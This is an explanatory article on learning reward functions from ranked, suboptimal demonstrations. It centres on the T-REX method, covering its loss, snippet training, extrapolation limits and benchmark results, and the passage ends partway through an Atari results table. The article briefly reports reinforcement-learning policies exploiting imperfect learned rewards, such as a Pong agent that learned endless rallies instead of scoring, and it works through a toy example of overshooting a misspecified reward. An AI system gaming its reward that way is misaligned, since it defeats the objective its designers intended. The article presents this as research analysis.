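# Learning rewards that surpass the demonstrator from ranked and suboptimal demonstrations

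## What limits a learner that copies its teacher?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples of someone else performing it. Engineers use it when they can show or recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula for it, as with driving, the standard case. The examples are often poor. People are usually clumsier steering a robot arm by remote control than using their own hands, and a learner that copies their examples faithfully will copy the clumsiness too. Some researchers have therefore tried to work out what the teacher was attempting and train the learner to do that well. One family of methods does this by comparing worse examples with better ones.

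### A robot and a clumsy runner

A simulated robot must learn to run forward as fast as it can without falling, but it has only a few recordings of a bad runner to learn from. At each instant the robot is in some *state*, which consists of its joint angles, speed and body height. It takes an *action*, here a set of motor torques, and physics determines the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states (and sometimes actions) in one attempt at the task. The *demonstrator* is the person or policy in the recordings, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that the learner receives.

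A *reward function* attaches a number to each state, say the robot's forward speed at that instant. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ is

$$J(\pi \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big].$$

In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries a policy, adds up the rewards, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. This requires a reward function, but in imitation learning nobody supplies one. The *true reward* is the one the demonstrator is trying to earn. The learner never sees it, though researchers use it afterwards to score results. A *learned reward* is the learner's estimate of the true reward.

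"Better than the demonstrator" can mean better than the average demonstration or better than the best one. Suppose three recordings of the runner cover 4, 6 and 11 metres, an average of 7. A robot that covers 9 metres beats the average but not the best. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) define both standards in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. A policy beats the demonstrator if its expected true return exceeds the mean return of the demonstrations, and beats the best demonstration if that return exceeds the maximum. When the demonstrations vary a lot, the lower standard is easy to meet, because a robot could meet it just by faithfully copying the 11-metre run.

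Most experiments in this field use two sets of benchmarks. The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari games such as Breakout and Pong, where the learner receives the screen image as input and the game's score serves as the true reward. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which simple robots, such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, have to move forward. The usual optimiser is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through small updates.

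### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to imitate. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels, and chooses the parameters that make those actions most probable. It doesn't use the true reward, so if the demonstrator is a runner who drags a foot on every third stride, the policy is trained to do the same.

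Syed and Schapire prove this limit in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. If the cloned policy errs in predicting the demonstrator's action at a rate $\epsilon$, its expected return is above or below the demonstrator's by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Better prediction brings the clone's return closer to the demonstrator's, and perfect prediction makes the two equal.

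A clone may do slightly better than the demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly uniformly random, according to Brown and colleagues. A runner who stumbles occasionally, each time differently, still takes the sensible action most often in any given posture, so a clone that favours the most common action avoids some of the stumbles. It still copies systematic faults like the dragging foot. A clone can also do much worse than its teacher, because small errors put the robot in postures that the recordings don't contain.

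The same researchers measured this on nine tasks, using demonstrations from policies partially trained with PPO. All figures are returns under the true reward.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
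| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Q\*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.8 |
| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 530.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 426.5 |

The clone did worse than the average demonstration on six of the nine tasks and beat the best demonstration only on Q\*bert. Copying therefore strongly tends to limit a learner to about the average of its demonstrations, with some exceptions.

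### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on that reward then produces a policy. In principle, this is more promising than copying when the teacher is clumsy, because a reward also applies in states the demonstrator never visited. A robot that inferred a reward for speed from the runner's demonstrations could find a better gait by itself.

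In practice, most IRL methods lose this advantage because they look for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal. Such a reward has to count the dragging foot as good behavior. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) argues that a reward of this kind justifies what the demonstrator did, while the learner needs to know what the demonstrator meant to do.

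The classic algorithm makes the problem easy to see. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where the features $\phi$ are known and the weights $w^*$ are not. For driving, the features might record a collision or the lane the car is in. Every policy then has a vector of *feature expectations*, the discounted amount of each feature that it accumulates on average:

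$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad J(\pi \mid R^*) = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is below some small $\epsilon$. A suitable mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Since the weights have length at most 1,

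$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

This result is elegant because it holds even if the algorithm never recovers the true weights. But it also limits how well the learner can do, since the absolute value on the left means that the learner can't be much worse or much better than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire (2008) remark in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the learner is sure to do almost as well as the expert and also "almost as badly".

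Later methods replaced hand-written features with neural networks but still aimed to match the demonstrator. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), a common baseline, trains a policy so that a second network cannot distinguish its states and actions from the demonstrator's. GAIL's results are weak evidence for a ceiling. In the Atari experiments of Brown, Goo and colleagues, it beat the average demonstration on one game of eight, Space Invaders, where it scored 370.2 against an average of 332.9 and a best of 600. But on Breakout it scored 0.28 where the average demonstration scored 14.5, which looks more like a failure to train at all. On Hopper, in the nine-task comparison, GAIL beat even the best demonstration. The feature-matching proof is stronger support for a ceiling on IRL than GAIL's results.

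### The reward of zero

A second difficulty with IRL is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, whether the demonstrator is good or bad. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in each of their three algorithms. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the trivial example of a reward that is zero in every state. Every policy then has a return of zero, so all policies are optimal, including those of the clumsy runner and a robot that lies on its back.

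Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. This rules out the zero reward, but it makes matters worse when the demonstrator is clumsy, because the policies it ranks lower include the ones that run properly. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models to reconstruct the objectives behind their training, still describes the ambiguity as a long-standing problem.

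One comparison is enough to dispose of the zero reward. Suppose someone tells the learner that the 11-metre run was better than the 4-metre run. A learned reward $\hat{R}$ that respects this must satisfy

$$\sum_{s \in \tau_{4\,\mathrm{m}}} \hat{R}(s) < \sum_{s \in \tau_{11\,\mathrm{m}}} \hat{R}(s),$$

and zero is not less than zero. If the two recordings are equally long, any other constant reward fails for the same reason. (If they are not, a constant bonus for every instant on the track can pass the test simply because the better run lasted longer.) A great many rewards still satisfy the inequality, and how quickly further comparisons narrow them down is a matter for theory. But the comparison has changed the question. The learner no longer has to suppose that any of the recordings is good, only that one is better than another.

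People make mistakes when they compare, so researchers usually turn the strict inequality into a probability. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. Write $\hat{J}(\tau)$ for the sum of learned rewards along a trajectory. The model puts the probability that a judge prefers trajectory $\tau_j$ to trajectory $\tau_i$ at

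$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\hat{J}(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat{J}(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat{J}(\tau_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{J}(\tau_j) - \hat{J}(\tau_i))}}.$$

Only the difference between the returns counts. If the learned reward gives one run a return of 3 and another a return of 1, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring run about 88 per cent of the time. Elo chess ratings similarly convert the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward to make the judges' recorded preferences as probable as possible. The zero reward predicts 50 per cent for every pair, so any reward that favours the preferred runs even slightly fits the judgements better.

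### Earlier routes past the ceiling

Before 2019, several groups had found ways for a learner to outperform its demonstrations. All of these methods needed extra information, and they differed mainly in how hard that information was to obtain.

Syed and Schapire asked for the sign of each feature: whether more of it is good or bad, other things being equal. With every feature written so that more is better, the unknown weights cannot be negative, and the task becomes a game between the learner, who picks a policy $\psi$ (possibly a random mixture), and an adversary who picks the least favourable weights:

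$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1} \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big].$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative, and up to a small error the learner's true return is at least the demonstrator's plus $v^*$. If some policy collects more of every good feature than the demonstrator does, $v^*$ is positive and the learner is certain to improve on the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. In a test in a small driving simulator, the demonstrator drove slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass, with 2.23 collisions and 8.0 departures from the road per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced those figures exactly, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures.

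A further run with no demonstrator gave the same medium speed and the same two zeros, so in this instance the result came from the feature signs, and the bad driver had no visible effect. Syed and Schapire also show that a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing so for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

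Labels on whole attempts are easier to get than signs on features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) gave the learner demonstrations labelled as successes or failures. They sought a policy that matches the feature expectations of the successes and departs from those of the failures. On simulated and real robot data, their method learned faster and generalised better than a standard IRL method that uses only successes, especially when there were few successes. However, the learner still aims to match the successes, and two labels cannot show that one failure came closer to success than another.

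In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) had the expert score trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then so is a trajectory's score, and ordinary linear regression from accumulated features to scores yields the weights. They tested the idea on navigation across a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares. The trajectories came from a policy that moved at random, and a program computed their scores from the true reward and then added errors. With each score off by up to 100 per cent, nine trajectories were enough to learn a policy far better than the random one that produced them. It was almost 0.8 times as good as the optimal policy, on a scale where the worst terrain counts as zero.

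In their error analysis, the learned reward's guarantee is tight for policies whose feature expectations lie within the range that the scored trajectories span, but it can loosen outside that range. This limitation applies to any such method, since a learner that surpasses every demonstration may well be outside the range. Numerical scores are also hard for a judge to give, because they have to approximate the actual sum of the judge's hidden rewards.

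Comparisons require less from people than demonstrations do, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that they are enough to train deep networks without a demonstrator. As a policy practises in a simulator, a person views pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. The system fits a reward network to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. The policy trains on the current learned reward while new pairs keep arriving. With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across a set of MuJoCo tasks. On Atari games, it used 5,500 comparisons and the results were less consistent. The policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in Enduro, a racing game,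 it outperformed the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The system also taught Hopper to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, with about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human work.

Learning a reward from human comparisons requires a person to be available throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that, in general, human feedback has to continue alongside reinforcement learning. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues published two years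 later, nonetheless learns its reward from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations and uses no human feedback once the policy begins to train.

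## How does a ranking of poor demonstrations become a reward?

T-REX starts from a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The ranking can come from someone who compares the demonstrations in pairs or rates each on a scale. In most of their experiments, Brown and colleagues instead ranked the demonstrations by their true returns, which they withheld from the learner. T-REX fits a reward function to the ranking, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward.

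### A classifier for pairs of trajectories

The reward function is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. It takes one state $s$ and outputs one number, $\hat{R}_\theta(s)$. A trajectory's score, $\hat{J}_\theta(\tau)$, is the sum of these outputs over its states.

The parameters start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. Training has to bring them into the same order as the ranking. For every pair in which $\tau_i$ ranks below $\tau_j$, the Bradley–Terry model turns the two sums into a probability that $\tau_j$ is the better one. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over the pairs:

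$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat{J}_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat{J}_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat{J}_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual one for training classifiers. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the network assigns the correct order a probability near one, about 0.69 when the two sums are equal, and increasingly more as the sums move apart in the wrong order. T-REX takes the loss from Christiano and colleagues, who set the target probability to one half when a judge called two clips equally good and dropped the pair when the judge couldn't compare them.

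The gradient of the loss shows how a single pair changes the network. Let $P$ be the probability that the network currently gives to the correct order. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{ij} = -(1 - P)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \hat{J}_\theta(\tau_j) - \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_\theta(\tau_i)\big].$$

A training step on this pair raises the better trajectory's score relative to the worse one's. The change is large when $P$ is low and shrinks as $P$ approaches 1, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the network ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

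The ranking compares whole trajectories, so it doesn't identify which states made a trajectory good. Training can still recover some of this information because the same parameters score every state. In recordings of the clumsy runner, an upright torso appears in good and bad runs alike, so the updates that raise and lower its score roughly cancel. Long strides appear mostly in the better runs, so their score rises.

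Learning the reward becomes a binary classification problem of predicting which of two trajectories ranks higher. The input consists only of states, so training doesn't require the demonstrator's actions, and for an Atari game a video of the screen is enough. Training doesn't require the environment either, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed a new round of reinforcement learning for every set of weights. Brown and colleagues describe removing this inner loop as an efficiency gain in their later paper on D-REX, a successor to T-REX that generates its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy.

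A method can also learn a reward from an ordered list instead of pairs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) starts with trajectories that people have sorted into rating classes. It draws one trajectory from each class to form an ordered list without ties, then trains the reward with a squared error over that list.

T-REX does not use the environment until its second step. The researchers freeze $\theta$ and train a policy with PPO, using $\hat{R}_\theta(s)$ in place of the true reward. On Atari, this takes 50 million frames of play. *TROFI* (2025) does not need the environment even for this step. It trains a reward with the T-REX loss, uses it to label every state in a stored dataset, and learns the policy from the labelled data.

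Once the reward is frozen, nothing corrects it when the policy reaches states unlike any in the demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX and D-REX for this, and its own method keeps adjusting the scoring model with data the policy collects as it learns.

### What a ranking leaves open

A model with one parameter is enough to show what the loss can and can't determine. Suppose three runs cover distances of 1, 2 and 3 metres, ranked in that order, and the learned return is $w$ times the distance. Two of the three pairs are 1 metre apart and the third is 2 metres apart, so the loss is

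$$\mathcal{L}(w) = 2\log(1 + e^{-w}) + \log(1 + e^{-2w}).$$

The loss equals about 4.75 at $w = -1$, 2.08 at $w = 0$, 0.75 at $w = 1$, 0.27 at $w = 2$ and 0.01 at $w = 5$. The three comparisons show that $w$ is positive, meaning that farther is better, but they don't determine its size. Every positive $w$ puts the runs in the right order, and a larger one only raises the probability that the model assigns to that order. The loss therefore keeps falling as $w$ grows, and no finite value minimises it.

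The same happens with many parameters. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on data that some set of weights can classify without error. They proved that gradient descent on this kind of loss makes the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the direction of the weight vector approaches the one that separates the data by the widest margin. The theorem doesn't fully carry over to T-REX, which uses deep networks and the Adam optimiser. According to Soudry and colleagues, Adam can lead to a different direction. The theorem does suggest that the scale of a T-REX reward depends partly on when the researchers stop training, which was after 10,000 steps in MuJoCo and usually 30,000 on Atari.

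More comparisons wouldn't supply the missing scale. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much an unlimited amount of each kind of data would reveal about a reward. Multiplying the reward by any positive constant leaves error-free comparisons unchanged, so they can't reveal the constant.

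A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does, because the error rate shows how large the judge considers the difference to be. If judges prefer the 2-metre run to the 1-metre run 73 per cent of the time, and their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then $w$ must be about 1. If they prefer it 88 per cent of the time, $w$ is about 2. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair judged many times. A single ranking of twelve demonstrations doesn't establish the form of the noise or provide repeated judgements of each pair.

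The ranking doesn't determine the reward's scale. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but an arbitrary scale can cause problems for the optimiser, and several of T-REX's implementation details address this.

### From twelve demonstrations to thousands of examples

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used twelve demonstrations, which form $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ pairs. A network with thousands of parameters could memorise which demonstration ranks higher in each pair and learn nothing about the game. T-REX therefore trains on pairs of *snippets*, short pieces cut from the trajectories. A 1,000-step run contains 951 different 50-step snippets, so two such runs yield about 900,000 pairs. For MuJoCo, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets from 1,000-step runs. For most Atari games, they drew 6,000 pairs, with snippets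 of 50 to 100 observations.

Some of the training labels are wrong, because each snippet inherits the rank of the trajectory it came from, whatever happens in the snippet. Suppose an 11-metre run begins with the robot getting up from the floor, while a 4-metre run contains a few good strides before a fall. If the program compares those two pieces, the label ranks getting up above the good strides. The method relies on better runs containing better stretches more often than not. Over thousands of pairs, cross-entropy training moves the predicted probability for a kind of snippet towards the share of pairs in which the label favours it, so occasional wrong labels weaken the learned preference without reversing it.

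Wrong labels also limit the scale of the learned reward. Once some labels contradict each other, a network that hasn't memorised them incurs a large loss when it is overconfident, so ever larger outputs no longer reduce the loss. But the scale at which the network settles then reflects how often a good run contains a bad stretch, not how much the demonstrator cares about the difference.

Short snippets did not work in Enduro, where a policy trained on the reward learned from them scored no points. For that game the researchers instead used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories, cropping up to five frames from the start of each trajectory and keeping only every third to sixth frame of the rest.

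In the standard procedure, the two snippets in a pair have the same length, so a constant bonus at every step adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out of the loss. This keeps a constant bonus from fitting the rankings just because the better runs last longer, but it also means that training can't determine the constant. The rewards $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{R} + 5$ fit the pairs equally well, but the best behaviour under each may differ for a robot whose attempt ends when it falls. An extra 5 points per step makes it more worthwhile to stay up, and a deduction of 5 points per step can make an early fall the best option.

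Atari games add a problem of timing because the screen changes as the game goes on. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall. A random pair of snippets could match a late screen from a bad game, with many bricks gone, with an early screen from a good game, with the wall still whole. The network would then learn from the pair's label that a whole wall is better. To prevent this, T-REX first picks a snippet from the worse trajectory, starting at some time $t_i$, and then picks one from the better trajectory that starts at a time $t_j \ge t_i$. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random pairing. They suggest this is likely because it removes the misleading pairs and encourages a reward that rises as the player makes progress.

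Under this rule, the better snippet never starts earlier than the worse one, so a reward that only increased with elapsed time would correctly order every pair with different starting times, even if the demonstrations were ranked at random. High accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what separates good play from bad, especially if something on the screen tracks elapsed time.

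The game score is an obvious candidate, and it has the further defect of being the true reward. Brown and colleagues blank out the score and the number of lives in every game, so that the network can't do its job by looking at the score alone, for instance by counting its digits. They also hide other counters that give progress away:

- the sector number and the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider
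- the half of the dashboard that shows the car's position in Enduro
- the divers collected and the oxygen meter in Seaquest
- the power level and the inventory in Hero

Only the gameplay remains, in stacks of four consecutive frames, because a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving.

### Preparing the reward for the optimiser

In the MuJoCo tasks, Brown and colleagues guard against overfitting with an *ensemble*, a group of networks that solve the same problem separately. They train five reward networks on different random pairs of snippets and use the average of the five outputs as the robot's reward. With as few as nine demonstrations, a single network can easily fit a chance pattern in the data, and five networks are less likely to make the same random error. But all five learn from the same runs, so if every fast run also leans to the left, averaging won't remove a preference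 for leaning left.

The ranking doesn't fix the scale of the networks' outputs, so one network's outputs may be ten times as large as another's and would dominate a plain average. The researchers therefore divide each network's output by its standard deviation before averaging.

They then add a *control penalty*, which reduces the robot's reward when it uses large motor torques. The penalty comes from OpenAI Gym, the software toolkit that supplies the tasks, and Brown and colleagues describe it as a standard safety assumption in robotics. Optimising the penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the learned reward is necessary. Still, part of the objective comes from the researchers rather than the ranking. The penalty also makes the scale of the learned reward matter. If the learned reward doubles while the penalty stays the same, the penalty counts half as much relative to it.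 The ranking contains no information about how to weight the two, so dividing the learned reward by its standard deviation sets their relative weight by convention.

On Atari there is no penalty to balance, but PPO learns poorly when rewards are badly scaled. Here the researchers pass each output of the network through a *sigmoid*, the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A state with a higher learned reward still has a higher reward afterwards. The order of whole trajectories can change, however. Take two trajectories of two states each:

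| Trajectory | Learned rewards | Sum | After the sigmoid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and −1 | 3 | 0.98 and 0.27 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.73 and 0.73 | 1.46 |

The network ranks A above B, but PPO receives more reward for B because the sigmoid favours steady, moderate rewards over rare large ones. The cross-entropy loss uses the rewards before the sigmoid, so training did not ensure that the transformed rewards preserve the ranking. The sigmoid's outputs are also always positive, so the agent earns some reward for every frame it survives. Comparing equal-length snippets left the constant added to each frame's reward undetermined, but the sigmoid makes it positive.

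### Past the best demonstration

This process produces a reward that fits the demonstrations. For a learner to outperform the best demonstration, the reward must also be accurate for trajectories better than any in the training data, which is called *reward extrapolation*.

The three runs of 1, 2 and 3 metres show how this can fail. Suppose the runner was trying to stop at a mark 5 metres from the start, and the true return of a run of distance $d$ is $25 - (d - 5)^2$. The learned return is still $w$ times the distance, with $w = 1$ here.

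| Distance (metres) | In the demonstrations? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 21 | 3 |
| 5 | no | 25 | 5 |
| 7 | no | 21 | 7 |
| 10 | no | 0 | 10 |

The true and learned returns rank the three demonstrations in the same order, but they diverge beyond 5 metres. A robot that can reach 10 metres will go there to maximise the learned reward and get a true return of 0, which is below the worst demonstration. If the farthest it could go were between 3 and 7 metres, it would beat the best demonstration, and T-REX would look like a success.

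The error can't be detected from the loss, because the wrong reward fits the ranking slightly better than the right one. At $w = 6$ the linear reward has a loss of 0.0050 on the three pairs, while the true return, put into the same formula, has a loss of 0.0076. Another hundred runs of between 1 and 3 metres wouldn't help, because both returns rise throughout that range. The demonstrations would have to include a run that overshoots the mark, such as one of 8 metres that the judge ranked below the 3-metre run.

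*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a counterexample to the T-REX loss with one state and three actions. It also applies to D-REX, which uses the same loss. The loss can fail on a problem this small because the demonstrations may use only the second and third actions. Comparing them then does not constrain the reward of the first action, which may be the best or the worst of the three.

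The reward beyond the demonstrations therefore depends on the model's *inductive bias*, which is the tendency of its structure and training procedure to produce one function out of the many that fit the data. In the example, the bias is easy to see because it consists entirely of the choice of a straight line, but it takes experiments to find out what a neural network's bias is.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks of ReLU units on various curves and examined their predictions outside the training range. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it's positive and zero otherwise. Almost as soon as the data ended, the predictions became straight lines along any direction from the origin, and a linear fit explained more than 99 per cent of their variation. So networks trained on quadratic, cosine or square-root functions predicted poorly outside the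 range, however well they fitted inside it. The researchers proved that the predictions must become linear for two-layer networks of unlimited width.

T-REX's MuJoCo reward networks use ReLU units, so they probably behave in much the same way, although Xu and colleagues trained on exact target values with a squared loss rather than on rankings. This behavior would suit the MuJoCo tasks well, because they need a reward that keeps rising with speed, but it would be a poor fit for a robot that has to stop at a mark.

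ReLU networks don't always learn the true function, even when it is linear. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the networks extrapolated linear functions accurately if the training data extended in all directions around the origin, but much less accurately if one input was constant or some inputs were never negative. A few recordings of a robot that runs badly are likely to have similar gaps. If none of them shows the robot leaning back at speed, for example, the data doesn't determine what reward it would receive for doing so.

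A different network would bring a different bias. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their input could extrapolate a quadratic function, but a four-layer network of the same units could not. The bias is also hard to predict from the individual units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that the output of a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit rises steadily on one side and flattens towards zero on the other.

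Unlike speeds and distances, pixel brightness has a fixed range, so extrapolation on Atari means scoring new arrangements of familiar objects. For Space Invaders, Brown and colleagues searched a set of test trajectories for the screen with the highest learned reward. It showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared all the aliens. The network had apparently learned that fewer aliens are better and extended the pattern to zero.

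A learner can also surpass its demonstrations without such extrapolation, because a return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. If a poor runner runs well for two seconds between stumbles, the reward network can learn from those two seconds what good running looks like. A policy that runs that well for the whole attempt will beat every demonstration while staying in states the network was trained on. This is the safer way to improve, since the reward only has to be accurate in those states.

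Brown and colleagues think that their rewards extrapolate well because a large number of pairwise constraints keeps the network from overfitting. Many comparisons rule out many wrong rewards, and ranked failures add variety by showing the network what to avoid, but comparisons among runs of 1 to 3 metres can't rule out a reward that is wrong at 10 metres. Researchers check whether a particular reward extrapolates by plotting its predicted returns against the true returns of trajectories better than any demonstration. Daniel Seita recommends the same check in a blog post on the method, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, and takes a strong correlation as a sign that extrapolation is likely to work. The plot requires true returns, which benchmarks supply but real tasks usually don't. Someone who applies T-REX to a real robot therefore has to judge from knowledge of the task whether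 what made one demonstration better than another will still be an improvement at 10 metres.

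## How far did rewards learned from rankings surpass the demonstrations?

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three MuJoCo robots and eight Atari games, where they could use true returns to measure how far a policy surpassed its demonstrations. They generated most of the demonstrations by training a PPO agent on the true reward, saving its policy at intervals, and recording one demonstration from each saved policy, or *checkpoint*. Early checkpoints perform badly and later ones usually do better, so the demonstrations vary in quality.

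This test is easier in one respect than one with human demonstrators. The demonstrator is a PPO agent whose training the researchers stopped early, and T-REX also trains its policy with PPO. PPO could therefore probably learn better behaviour than the demonstrator's, and the open question was whether the learned reward would lead to it.

### Three simulated robots

The robots were HalfCheetah, Hopper and a four-legged one called Ant. For each robot, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 5 training steps, up to step 500, and recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each checkpoint. They kept only the worst trajectories and grouped them into overlapping *stages* of increasing quality. The stages held the worst 9, 12 and 24 trajectories for HalfCheetah, the worst 9, 12 and 18 for Hopper, and the worst 12 and 40 for Ant.

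The table gives distance travelled, the researchers' measure of performance. Each figure for a learned policy is the mean of 25 trials, five from each of five training runs. The baselines are GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which estimates the demonstrator's actions from successive states and then clones them. Unlike T-REX and BCO, GAIL received the demonstrator's real actions.

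| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
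| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

Policies trained with T-REX travelled farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. On Hopper they went nearly as far as PPO did with the true reward, even when T-REX learned from the nine worst demonstrations. They fell further short of PPO on HalfCheetah, where in stage 1 they went almost four times as far as the best demonstration but less than a quarter as far as PPO did with the true reward.

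Videos of HalfCheetah suggest that in stage 1 the learned reward sped up the demonstrated gait but did not lead the robot to a different one. The robot crawled in the demonstrations, and the T-REX policy also crawled, only faster. The policy reached a near-optimal gait only in stage 3, where the demonstrations were better.

Ant was a failure. Its stage 1 result counts as a win over the best demonstration, but 4.9 is a tiny distance for a robot that can cover 182. In stage 2 the learner had 40 demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6, and it managed only 7.3. BCO went more than three times as far with no learned reward at all. (When the researchers ranked the same demonstrations by when the agent produced them, the results were comparable on most stages, but Ant covered only 1.3 in stage 2.)

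### Eight Atari games

For each Atari game, the researchers recorded twelve full games from PPO checkpoints, usually 50 training updates apart. They spaced the checkpoints more closely in Seaquest, where PPO improved quickly. In Enduro they began at update 3,100, because PPO scored nothing until after update 3,000. GAIL performed badly when trained on poor demonstrations, so they trained it on ten games from the checkpoint that had produced the best demonstration. Each T-REX score below is an average over 30 games for the best of three training runs, and choosing the best run favours T-REX.

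| Game | T-REX | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | GAIL | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 1,332 | 686.0 | 355.5 | 568 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 32 | 14.5 | 0.28 | 13 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 84 | 39.8 | 0.28 | 8 |
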